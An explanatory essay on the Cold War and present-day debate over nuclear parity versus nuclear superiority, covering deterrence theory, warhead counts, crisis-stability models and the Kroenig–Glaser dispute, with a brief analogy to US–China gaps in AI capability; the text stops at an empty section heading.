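# Nuclear Parity, Nuclear Superiority and AI Capability Gaps

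## The nuclear dispute and the AI question

Nuclear parity is rough equality between the nuclear forces of two rival states, and nuclear superiority is a marked advantage of one over the other. During the Cold War, strategists disagreed over which made war between the United States and the Soviet Union less likely. Some thought peace was safest when each country could destroy the other even after being struck first, while others thought it was safest when the United States had a clear advantage. The debate faded after the Cold War ended in 1991 and returned after 2006 with the claim that the United States was regaining the ability to disarm its rivals. In a similar debate about the United States and China, people who work on artificial intelligence now ask whether the world is safer when the leading state is far ahead or when its rival is close behind.

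### Deterrence, first strike and second strike

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by threatening harm that it will not want to suffer. In *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, Brooks, Gavin and Arbatov summarize nuclear deterrence as the idea that a state whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack is unlikely to be conquered, because no adversary would accept its own annihilation to gain the territory.

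Around 1960, West Berlin lay deep in hostile territory, and Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both recognised that conventional forces alone could not hold it. They relied mainly on the threat to use nuclear weapons to keep the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, from carrying out his threats to the city. But losing West Berlin would not have put the American homeland in danger. Strategists call the use of one's own arsenal to protect somebody else extended deterrence, and it is harder to make believable than a promise to answer an attack on oneself. Part of the case for nuclear superiority grew out of that difficulty.

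Deterrence depends on what the victim has left after an attack. A first strike is an attack meant to disarm the other side, and a second strike is the retaliation the victim can still deliver afterward. Bombers that are not on alert are vulnerable to a first strike. Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) reports that the Soviet Union did not keep its long-range bombers on alert because it expected to have time to launch or disperse them. A surprise missile attack on their airfields would have caught them on the ground. The United States kept about 30 percent of its bombers ready to take off within roughly fifteen minutes, each carrying about 22 nuclear weapons on average, to get as many weapons as possible into the air before an attack arrived.

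The usual example of a second-strike weapon is a missile submarine at sea. An enemy that cannot find the submarine cannot destroy it, so it can still fire after the bombers and land-based missiles are gone. This protection depends on keeping submarines at sea. According to Norris and Cochran, 60 to 65 percent of American missile submarines were at sea at any time during the Cold War, and about half of those could launch within minutes. The Soviet Union kept only 15 to 20 percent at sea, and a similar share sat at the dockside with missiles that could reach the United States from there. Mutual vulnerability exists when each of two states can devastate the other even after a first strike.

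The remaining distinction is between counterforce, which means targeting the enemy's weapons and command systems, and targeting its cities. In 1962 the United States began placing Minuteman missiles in silos around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Aiming a Soviet warhead at one of those silos would be counterforce, while aiming it at Chicago would be city targeting.

The choice between targeting an enemy's nuclear forces (counterforce) and threatening its cities affects how many weapons a state wants and when it would use them. Counterforce favours whoever strikes early, because an empty silo is not worth hitting, and it takes more warheads each time the enemy builds another missile. A threat to cities works as well late as early and needs only a modest number of surviving warheads, so a state content with that threat can at some point stop building. A state might still want counterforce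 for damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy can do, whether by striking its forces or by defending against them. The most ambitious form of damage limitation is nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy all of a rival's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike.

Strategists judge forces by two kinds of stability. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first when war looks possible. Bombers parked in the open weaken it, because their owner may feel it must use them before they are destroyed, while submarines at sea strengthen it. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressure to build more weapons in response to the other's buildup.

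### The balance from 1945 to 2026

Kristensen and Norris (2013) note in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that secrecy keeps exact warhead numbers from the public, and their own figures are estimates. NNSA, the government agency responsible for American warheads, publishes official yearly figures for the American stockpile from 1962 onwards in *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). The Soviet Union released virtually nothing about its forces. The Soviet figures below, and the American figures for the years before 1962, come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a reprint by the campaign group CNDP of yearly estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. The Russian figure for 2013 is Kristensen and Norris's estimate of the military stockpile, which excludes retired warheads.

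| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads | American warheads for each Soviet or Russian one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 7.7 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,339 | 3.7 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,393 | 1.0 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 45,000 | 0.5 |
| 2013 | 4,804 | 4,480 | 1.1 |

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and then superiority through the 1960s. Between 1955 and 1967, the ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell by three quarters, while the difference grew from under 3,000 warheads to nearly 23,000. Neither measure matters much to a strategist who thinks a few hundred surviving warheads are plenty.

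Parity came in the 1970s, though the date is again uncertain. The Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in 1978, but these totals include short-range weapons for use on a battlefield. In strategic warheads, the long-range kind that one superpower would fire at the other's homeland, the Pentagon still counted an American lead of 9,200 to 5,000 at the start of 1979 and 9,000 to 7,000 two years later. Norris and Cochran think that the Pentagon's published figures were too low for both sides. The superpowers had begun to write limits into treaties in 1972, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and SALT I, which restricted some of the missiles themselves. The world total still grew, passing 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, when the Soviet Union had nearly two for every American one.

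The American and Russian arsenals shrank steeply after 1991. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads that year to 3,748 in September 2023, according to NNSA. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400. Each country has about 1,770 deployed warheads, although Russia has about ten times as many short-range weapons as the United States (ExchangeMonitor, 2026, *Russia maintains largest nuclear weapons stockpile, report says*). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has gone from roughly 250 warheads in 2013 to about 600, with more in production. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *Fears of nuclear arms race rise as US-Russia treaty expires*).

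### Two views of what keeps the peace

On one view, security rests on both sides being vulnerable. Brooks and colleagues credit the political scientist Robert Jervis with the most powerful statement of this view, in a 1989 book. The argument is that once a state has a second-strike capability, its enemy cannot win a full-scale nuclear war however many more warheads it owns, because it will lose its own cities anyway. Weapons and plans for prevailing in such a war are then a waste of money, and dangerous if they make the other side fear for its ability to retaliate. The prospect of such destruction gives both governments a strong reason to behave carefully in a crisis. A state should therefore accept its own vulnerability, stop building when it has enough weapons, and sign treaties that leave the other side able to retaliate. McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara, who had served Kennedy as national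 security adviser and secretary of defence, wrote with two colleagues in 1982 that a general nuclear war would bring "ruin to all and victory to none".

On the other view, security depends on one side being stronger, preferably one's own. Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) argues against this position but explains its logic clearly. In a crisis between two nuclear states, the weaker one knows it would fare worse in a nuclear war, so it has more reason to back down, and the stronger state gets its way without firing anything. Superiority also allows damage limitation. If deterrence fails, perhaps through an accident or a misjudgement, a state that can destroy part of the enemy's arsenal loses fewer of its own people. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, therefore wants the United States to keep a favourable balance over China at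 "each rung of the escalation ladder", meaning at every level of violence up to all-out war. China's growth has given the position new supporters, since Washington now has to deter two large nuclear rivals at once. Its defenders can also point out that American leaders, while negotiating arms control, kept buying counterforce systems well beyond what stability required, as Brooks and colleagues note, and often acted as if primacy would bring political leverage.

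Hardly anyone in either camp expects a country to come out of a full-scale nuclear exchange in good shape, but the camps disagree about crises that stop short of one. One holds that a survivable second-strike capability cancels out any advantage in numbers, so the outcome of a crisis depends on other things, such as which government cares more about the issue. The other holds that leaders weigh how much worse off they would be than the enemy, so the balance of forces affects every confrontation, even those in which nobody mentions nuclear weapons. The camps also disagree about whether a second-strike capability, once acquired, can be relied on to last.

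The chronology alone does not settle the dispute. The three crises that Brooks and colleagues call the most dangerous for the United States, over Korea, Berlin and Cuba, all happened during the years of American superiority, which seems to count against the second view. Its supporters can reply that the danger came from Soviet ambitions and that the American advantage helped to contain them. Parity did not guarantee calm either, because superpower hostility returned in the late 1970s, just as the two sides' totals were evening out. Brooks and colleagues attribute most of these changes in tension to political disputes, above all over Europe, and think that the rivalry eased when the governments resolved them. They also raise the more basic difficulty that nobody can observe why a war did not start. They nonetheless find it hard to imagine that nuclear deterrence did not play the central part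 in keeping the great powers from fighting each other.

### The same question about AI

American policy is to gain the largest possible lead over China in AI. This is the equivalent of seeking nuclear superiority, and it rests on much the same hope that a state far enough ahead can discourage its rivals and set the terms. Others warn that a large lead is itself dangerous. A state that sees its rival pulling ahead may fear how the rival will later use its strength, and may prefer to act while it still can, by sabotage or force. This worry resembles the case for crisis stability, except that the weapon in question may not exist yet.

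The AI capability gap is the distance, on a stated measure, between the best AI of the leading state (the leader) and that of its rival (the laggard). It is different from a gap in power. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, holds that armed forces more often gain advantages by working a new technology into their training, doctrine and routines than by inventing it, and that this integration is slow. If so, a leader could be well ahead in models but only a little ahead in anything that would frighten a rival. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, because such a system might do much of the integration itself.

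As in the nuclear arms race, two great powers are competing over a technology that each fears in the other's hands, and the choice again seems to lie between a commanding lead and a close race. The analogy may fail because a lead in AI might give the winner a greater advantage. In 1962 the United States had nearly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union still had more than 3,000. A state that pulled far enough ahead in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals, who could not resist or recover.

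## Mutual vulnerability, and why it is not the same as parity

### Retaliation before numbers

The case for vulnerability was already being made in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led their design, thought that they favoured aggressors because so much depended on surprise. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) replied that this was true only if the attacker need not fear retaliation. A country that destroyed its enemy's cities but lost its own hours later would gain little by striking first, and even the victor would suffer far more destruction than Germany had in the Second World War. Brodie thought that a good chance of retaliation, or even a belief that there was a good chance, would be enough to deter an attack.

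Brodie therefore thought the most urgent task was to make sure that the United States could retaliate after an attack. In his view, the main purpose of its armed forces had changed from winning wars to averting them. If both sides could retaliate, he thought it would make "relatively little difference" that one had more bombs, because that side would still suffer incalculable destruction.

Brodie wanted the government to work at guaranteeing retaliation, but by the late 1950s many people thought that having the bomb was guarantee enough. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, argued against this belief. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did much of its work for the US Air Force. He criticized, among others, the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Soviet attack would be folly even if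 the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter imagined the ten bombers at ten separate sites, each in a shelter that could withstand anything short of a crater opening underneath it. He put a bomber's chance of surviving the Soviet attack at about one in a million.

Wohlstetter lists six hurdles that a second-strike force must clear. It must run for years in peacetime without ruinous cost or accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the defences, and destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters. Every type of weapon had trouble with at least one of these. Submarines could hide from an attack, but jamming or the loss of communication centres might keep the order from reaching them. Small missiles were easy to scatter and protect,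 but they had less room for decoys to fool the defences. Buying more weapons would not solve the problem, because the attacker could destroy them for much less than they cost. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and one Soviet missile costing perhaps 16 million might destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that missed or failed, the attacker had a cost advantage of ten to one or better.

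Wohlstetter therefore thought the American reaction to the 1957 Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, was confused. Washington had sped up its bomber and missile programmes and arranged to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, where the Soviet Union could hit them with little warning. These measures made the two arsenals look more evenly matched but did little to improve the American ability to retaliate.

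### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Exposed forces are dangerous even when neither government wants a war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compared this to a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot out of fear of him.

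A government's incentive to strike first depends heavily on whether the enemy's weapons can survive the strike. Suppose that the government rates peace as a loss of 0 and suffering a surprise attack as a loss of 100. If the enemy's forces are exposed, the government can destroy most of them by striking first, and a war that it starts brings a loss of only 20. If it thinks that the enemy will attack with probability *p*, waiting brings an average loss of 100*p*, so striking is the better choice once *p* is above 20 percent. If a first strike cannot reach the enemy's weapons, retaliation arrives almost undiminished and a war that the government starts brings a loss of 95, so it should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 95 percent likely. In a bad crisis, with an odd signal on the radar and generals urging action, a government might well put the chance of an attack at 30 percent.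 That is high enough to justify launching against exposed forces, but far too low to justify launching against survivable ones.

Schelling's version has the same structure. He gives peace a value of 1 and a war that both sides start at once a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h*, and suffering one is worth −*h*. Attacking yields (1 − *p*)*h* on average and waiting yields (1 − *p*) − *ph*, so attacking is better when *p* is greater than 1 − *h*. His main example sets *h* at 0.5, so the threshold is 50 percent. At 0.8 the threshold is 20 percent and at 0.05 it is 95 percent, the same thresholds as in the simpler calculation.

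Schelling asked whether fear could feed on itself, with each side's alarm adding to the other's until one attacked. Contrary to his initial intuition, he found that it does not when both sides calculate. In his model, each side has a fixed chance of attacking through error or irrationality, and both sides know both chances. If both chances are below the threshold, neither side attacks on purpose, and thinking about what the other fears changes nothing. If one is above it, the other side attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well. With a threshold of 50 percent, two governments that each have a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake leave each other alone. If one of those chances rises to 60 percent, war is certain, although holding back would leave both governments better off on average. In that case the frightened government attacks partly because it hopes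 to surprise the other, and if it had no way to do so, both would hold back.

Fear can still spiral in less deliberate ways. The man on the stairs may be nervous, and his nervousness may frighten the burglar, which makes the man more nervous still. A warning system can produce the same spiral even if nobody panics. A radar operator has to decide whether a mark on the screen is a bomber or a seagull. The more a government fears an attack, the less evidence it will require before it launches, and the more likely it is to start a war by mistaking a seagull for a bomber. Its rival sees the greater danger and requires less evidence too. Survivable forces slow the spiral because a government that can retaliate after the first explosions can wait for them before launching.

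### Equal forces that invite attack, unequal forces that do not

Schelling concluded that mutual deterrence depended on the balance being stable and had little to do with whether it was equal. Revolvers made the gunmen of the Old West equal, which gave each of them a reason to draw first. He also did not think that counting weapons could show which side was ahead, because 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving an attack.

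Two invented cases show how much parity and mutual vulnerability can differ. In the first, two countries each have 100 missiles in silos whose positions the other knows. Each missile carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets, so both countries have 1,000 warheads, which is exact parity. Each shot has an even chance of destroying a silo, as Schelling assumed for the missiles of his day. The country that attacks first can aim eight warheads at every silo, using 80 of its missiles. Each silo then has one chance in 256 of surviving, so on average fewer than one of the victim's 100 missiles is left. The attacker still has 20 missiles, whose 200 warheads can threaten the victim's cities. If the victim had attacked first, the result would have been the reverse. The victim can avoid this only by launching on a radar warning, before the warheads land, which brings back the risk of mistaking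 a seagull for an attack.

This vulnerability comes from putting several warheads on each missile. If each side instead had its 1,000 warheads on 1,000 single-warhead missiles, an attacker that fired all of them would destroy about 500 silos and have no missiles left, while the victim would still have about 500.

In the other case, one country has 1,000 warheads and its rival has 200, all on submarines that nobody can find. Despite its five-to-one lead, the stronger country could strike first, destroy every port and airfield on the other side, and still face 200 warheads. The weaker country also gains nothing by striking first, provided the stronger country has spread its weapons widely enough that 200 warheads cannot destroy most of them.

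The unequal pair has crisis stability because neither government would be safer if it struck first, however alarmed it became. The equal pair lacks it because each government would have to worry about losing its missiles by launching a few minutes too late. The pairs differ in the same way on arms-race stability. When both countries keep their missiles in exposed silos, every missile one adds puts at least one more of the other's at risk, so the other has to respond. The country with submarines doesn't have to respond if its rival builds another 1,000 warheads, as long as the submarines stay hidden and its missiles can get through.

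American planners saw both possibilities in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, President Johnson's secretary of defence, set them out in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written while he was preparing the 1968 budget. He thought it unlikely but possible that the Soviet Union would soon have big missiles with six accurate warheads each. The memorandum compares the ten-year cost of keeping a thousand pounds of missile payload ready to fire after an attack. For Minuteman missiles in silos, the cost was $6.9 million after a light Soviet attack and $62 million after a heavy one. For Polaris missiles on submarines, it was $31.8 million after either, so Polaris was more expensive only if the attack was light.

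McNamara's forecast for 1971 comes close to the unequal case. He expected the United States to have 1,045 intercontinental missiles against 660 to 1,000 for the Soviet Union, and 656 submarine missile launchers against 127 to 244. Even so, his staff estimated that if the United States struck first that year, the Soviet reply would kill 28 percent of Americans. By that estimate, the American lead would not have saved the country from destruction.

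Large equal forces can also be more stable than small ones. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs just over 200 to reduce it below 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A small lead therefore matters less as both arsenals grow, and a treaty that cuts both sides to low, equal numbers could leave them less safe. Schelling warned that this was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races. Multiple warheads also undermine much of the argument, because 240 missiles carrying ten warheads each could deliver those 2,400 shots.

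### Assured destruction and sufficiency

McNamara turned the argument into a standard for the budget. In a speech published as *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), he defined assured destruction as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The ability had to be real, and the enemy had to believe that the United States had it and would use it. To quantify unacceptable damage, he estimated that 400 warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy more than a third of its population and half of its industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 warheads.

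Strategists use the term "sufficiency" for the idea that a state can have enough nuclear weapons. Once its surviving weapons can do that much damage, more of them add little. By McNamara's own measure, American alert forces alone were more than five times what the United States needed. He defended the margin by saying that planners had to assume the worst plausible case, in which much of the American force was lost before it could fire. That rule is reasonable for one country, but if both follow it, each will see the other's extra weapons as a threat and build more of its own. McNamara noticed this and told Johnson in the memorandum that the Soviet Union seemed to regard American forces as a potential first-strike threat, and that it was spreading its new missiles among hardened silos for that reason.

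He was warier still of defences. His planning had paired assured destruction with damage limitation, but he rejected the most ambitious form of damage limitation as costly and probably infeasible. It would have tried to keep American deaths very low whatever the Soviet Union did. In *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967), he described a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" in which a heavy American missile defence would push the Soviet Union to build enough extra missiles to cancel it out. He had tried the argument a few months earlier on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

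The doctrine of mutual vulnerability reverses ordinary moral judgement about weapons. Schelling described weapons that can hurt only people as profoundly defensive, because they give their owner no reason to strike first. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles, or a shield over a capital, doesn't directly threaten civilians but can make a first strike worth considering.

### The nuclear revolution and its critics

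Robert Jervis gave the argument its most general form. His *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) defends assured destruction against the advocates of flexible response, who wanted limited nuclear options for a wide range of emergencies. Jervis held that deterrence was relatively easy because of the fear of devastation, which only a first-strike capability could remove. In *The meaning of the nuclear revolution* (1989), he argued that the prospect of nuclear war had changed what war meant, how leaders thought, and how the superpowers made military policy.

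*Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay on four recent books about the nuclear revolution thesis, lists the consequences of the thesis as others have developed it from this work. If neither side can win, arms racing is pointless, and nobody needs to fight a preventive war against a rising rival, because the rival cannot turn its growth into victory. Allies and strategic territory matter less. Crises should become rare, since the government defending the status quo usually cares more and will usually prevail. The thesis also holds that once two states are mutually vulnerable, neither can easily escape that condition.

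One objection is that if each government is confident that the other will not start a nuclear war, it may feel free to start a conventional one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into the Indian-held part of Kashmir, and the two armies fought for weeks around Kargil. Brodie recognized part of this problem in 1946, when he granted that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the political crises that lead to wars. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) reproduces the passage.

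Schelling answered that nobody can be sure of keeping a small war small. Governments in a crisis act on incomplete evidence and ambiguous warnings, they delegate authority, and their decisions depend on who happens to be present. A limited war therefore carries some risk of a general war that neither side chose, and that risk restrains both. McNamara's memorandum reflects the same worry. He thought a surprise attack without a preceding crisis especially unlikely, and expected that a nuclear war, if it came, would grow out of a crisis or a limited war. Schelling's argument works, but the restraint comes from a real danger of losing control, so the better two governments protect themselves against accidents, the less there is to deter smaller wars. The reviewer also points out that war becomes more likely if both sides try to win by running risks.

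The other objection starts from what the superpowers did. In four books published in 2020 or 2021, Brendan Green, Francis Gavin, Mark Bell, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press all ask why states with secure nuclear forces have gone on competing much as great powers did before 1945. Green, who worked through declassified papers from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, finds that neither superpower seems to have believed the thesis. Bell finds that states changed their foreign policies in quite different ways after getting the bomb, which the thesis cannot explain. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press add that a small arsenal can be a liability. The few weapons the Soviet Union had in the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime, but they would have been the first target if fighting had broken out.

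Craig and Amadae (2021), in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of Lieber and Press's book, reply that a policy can last for decades without being rational. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years, and most historians now think that domestic politics drove the refusal. They also distinguish American officers, who drew up plans to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War, from presidents, who made concessions over Berlin and Cuba to avoid an actual one. The great powers have not fought each other since 1945, and Craig and Amadae think this is enough to count as a revolution. Lieber and Press do not really contest the absence of great-power war, and all four books concede that major war between nuclear states has become less likely.

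The evidence of competition therefore counts against the prediction that mutual vulnerability makes states relax, but much less against the older claim that a survivable force deters an attack. The critics' argument about technology is more fundamental. Green, like Lieber and Press, argues that the survivability of arsenals has varied over time. Lieber and Press add that improvements in accuracy, sensors, data processing and artificial intelligence are now eroding the nuclear stalemate. If they are right, states have to maintain mutual vulnerability at some expense, and a state that tries to escape it may be acting sensibly. Jervis's followers thought that mutual vulnerability would more or less last by itself, but Wohlstetter never did, and his essay anticipated the critics' argument.

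### What the retaliation has to be like

The argument for mutual vulnerability depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. That requires surviving weapons and someone with authority who can still give the order. Brodie noticed that the president, his successors and the top commanders all worked in Washington, and he worried that a single bomb there could throw the country's resistance into complete confusion. The ability to retaliate also has to last as technology improves. Lieber and Press began arguing in 2006 that American counterforce weapons were putting Russia's ability to retaliate in doubt.

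Deterrence also requires the enemy to expect retaliation. Brodie thought that this expectation mattered more than the retaliation itself, which implies that a secret arsenal deters nobody. He called a concealed monopoly one of the most disastrous situations imaginable. But secrecy also protects many weapons from attack, so a state must let its rival know that its submarines exist without revealing where they are. Even experts can be misled when they rely on public information. In 1956 the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military research, wrote that hydrogen bombs were unlikely to fit on intercontinental missiles. They could, as Wohlstetter noted, and this fact, which had been secret, undermined much of Blackett's optimism about the balance.

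Finally, the retaliation has to be terrible enough, and people have disagreed about how much damage is enough. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told Eisenhower that eight bombs would finish the United Kingdom. McNamara wanted 400 warheads for use against the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well, and that shelters could change the number of weapons needed. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unprotected city of 900,000. With good blast shelters, the attacker would need about 60 for the same effect, and with shelters deep in rock, perhaps over a thousand.

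He also saw that a Soviet government facing defeat in a local war, or a revolt spreading from its satellites, might consider a nuclear strike the smaller risk. The earlier calculation can include this by assigning peace a loss of 50 instead of 0. If a war the government starts still means a loss of 95, it should strike only when it thinks an enemy attack is more than 90 percent likely, so survivable forces restrain even a fairly desperate government. If shelters have reduced the loss from that war to 60, the threshold drops to 20 percent, the same as when the enemy's weapons were exposed.

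## Superiority as leverage: does the stronger side win crises?

Wohlstetter noted that a government with good shelters has less to fear from a nuclear war, and he worried that this would tempt the Soviet Union to attack. Advocates of superiority hope that the side with less to fear from war can also make its opponents back down in crises short of war. If they are right, an advantage in forces is useful even when neither side can prevent the other from retaliating.

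### Why the side with less to lose might prevail

In 1976 Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, described one way this could happen. In his scenario, the Soviet Union fires part of its missile force at American silos, bomber bases and submarine ports. Many Americans die, but most cities survive. The president's surviving weapons are mainly submarine missiles, which at the time were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so he can only hit cities. If he does, the Soviet Union will destroy American cities with the missiles it held back. He may well decide not to retaliate, and a president who could foresee this might give way in a crisis before anyone fired.

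Colin Gray and Keith Payne reached a similar conclusion in *Victory Is Possible* (1980). The United States had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary, but Gray and Payne doubted that a president would keep the promise if he expected the Soviet reply to destroy his own country. They wanted accurate missiles, missile defences and civil defence, which together would keep American losses low enough for the country to recover.

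Nitze, Gray and Payne all imagined a government deciding whether to fight a nuclear war. Kroenig's version relies instead on brinkmanship, in which neither government would choose nuclear war but each can let a crisis grow more dangerous, hoping that the other will back down. Theorists of brinkmanship had mostly thought that the government that cared more about the issue would win. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that the balance of forces also affects how much danger each government will accept.

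Suppose, for illustration, that each government would lose 10 units by backing down, and that a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 for the weaker one and 50 for the stronger one. Each expects the other to give way if the crisis goes on long enough without a war. Standing firm is then worthwhile as long as the chance of war multiplied by the loss from war is below 10. The weaker government can accept a risk of up to 10 percent and the stronger one up to 20 percent, so the weaker one gives way first. But if the weaker government cared three times as much about the issue, it would lose 30 by backing down, so it would accept a risk of up to 30 percent and outlast its opponent.

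Extended deterrence makes the problem harder, because a protector usually cares less about an ally's territory than the ally's neighbour does. Suppose the protector values the territory at 2, the neighbour values it at 10, and each would lose 100 in a war. The protector will accept at most a 2 percent risk of war, and the neighbour 10 percent. To match the neighbour, the protector would have to cut its own loss from a war to 20.

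Kroenig expanded the theory into a book in 2018. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019) contains three reviews of the book and his reply, where he points out that the United States has more than thirty treaty allies and must be ready every day for a contest of nerve on behalf of any of them. He thinks this explains why American governments bought thousands of warheads when a few dozen on submarines would have given them a second-strike capability.

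Charles Glaser, one of the reviewers, mentions a drawback of superiority that the political scientist Robert Powell identified in 2003. A less vulnerable government presses harder in a crisis, so it may be more likely to suffer a nuclear attack. In the first example, two equally vulnerable governments would both stop at a risk of 10 percent. If one gains superiority and its opponent turns out to care three times as much as expected, the risk reaches 20 percent before the superior government backs down.

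### How much worse is a thousand warheads than a hundred?

Glaser accepts this reasoning but disputes the figures of 100 and 50. He thinks a war between two states with large survivable forces would do about the same damage to both, however many warheads each had. If the damage were 100 and 98, the two governments would accept risks of 10 and 10.2 percent, a difference too small to decide a crisis.

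Kroenig estimates the damage by counting warheads, cities hit and people killed. Glaser replies that such counts leave out fire, fallout and above all the collapse of an economy that has lost its ports, power and communications. He argues that after tens of explosions on major cities, further explosions would make little difference to what was left. Kroenig responds that further damage would still matter, because millions of people would still be alive and officials would still have a duty to protect them. He adds that in 1979, when the Soviet Union had more than twenty thousand warheads, the American defence secretary Harold Brown told Congress that he wanted to be able to hit Soviet nuclear forces to limit the damage to the United States.

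Brown's testimony shows that officials wanted to save lives if a war came, but not that they would have taken more risks in a crisis because they expected to save some. Glaser admits that history can do little to settle this, since hardly anyone has had to make such a decision.

Kroenig and Glaser agree about opponents with few weapons. Ten warheads would do far more harm than one, so a defence that could stop nine of the ten would strengthen the American position against North Korea. Kroenig also wrote that Glaser had conceded that no American relationship today, even with Russia, meets the conditions for mutual assured destruction. But Glaser had said that this followed from Kroenig's own calculation, in which a Russian retaliatory attack would destroy only 12 American cities. Glaser thinks that, by the usual definitions, one of the three rivals Kroenig examined (Russia, China and North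 Korea) can still destroy the United States in retaliation.

### Deterring an act and compelling one

Eisenhower's threat to use nuclear weapons if Khrushchev seized West Berlin was a deterrent threat, because Khrushchev could comply by doing nothing. In 1962 Kennedy demanded that Khrushchev remove missiles he had already sent to Cuba. Strategists call this compellence, which means using threats to make an opponent do or undo something. It is usually harder than deterrence, because the opponent has to retreat publicly.

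Preble and Ruiz build their case on this distinction in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They argue that a state defending its own territory has vital interests at stake, so its threat to retaliate is believable even if its force is modest. Demands on other states usually concern something less important, and few people believe that a government would start a nuclear war over it. Schelling classed both deterrence and compellence as coercion, but Preble and Ruiz call deterrence a form of dissuasion instead. They think advocates of superiority want to extract concessions with weapons suited to preventing an attack.

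Extended deterrence falls between the two, and Preble and Ruiz set it aside. Kroenig cannot ignore it, because the American promise to defend allies such as Estonia or Japan is his main reason for wanting superiority. Preble and Ruiz's paper is therefore a stronger argument against using nuclear weapons to make demands than against using them to protect allies.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published the best-known test of compellence in 2013, in the same issue of *International Organization* as Kroenig's article. Using Sechser's dataset of cases in which a state made a demand and backed it with a threat of force, they found that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to get their way than states without them. According to the blog Duck of Minerva, their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and have severe consequences for the state that uses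 them. In a 2017 book, according to Preble and Ruiz, Sechser and Fuhrmann reported that states with nuclear weapons succeeded in 16 percent of their attempts to coerce states without them, while states that had no nuclear weapons succeeded in 33 percent.

In a reply on the same blog, Kroenig (2013) argued that something must be wrong with the data, because Sechser and Fuhrmann's supplementary tables seemed to him to show that weak states were better at coercion than strong ones. A reader objected that the balance of conventional forces was significant at the usual 95 percent level in only 1 of 69 statistical models. Kroenig replied that he counted seven such models, and that in 10 of 29 models having nuclear weapons made a threat significantly less likely to succeed.

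Selection could explain why weak states do well. A weak state has strong reasons to make a threat only when it expects to win, while a powerful state often gets what it wants without threatening anyone, so the threats it does make are the difficult ones. Kroenig said Sechser and Fuhrmann's own checks ruled this out, but such selection is hard to correct for statistically.

The two articles also address different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied demands, and mainly compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that did not. Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other, and a state in his data could win a crisis just by keeping what it already had. Both findings could be correct if superiority helps a state keep what it has but not take what another state has.

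### Twenty crises counted fifty-two times

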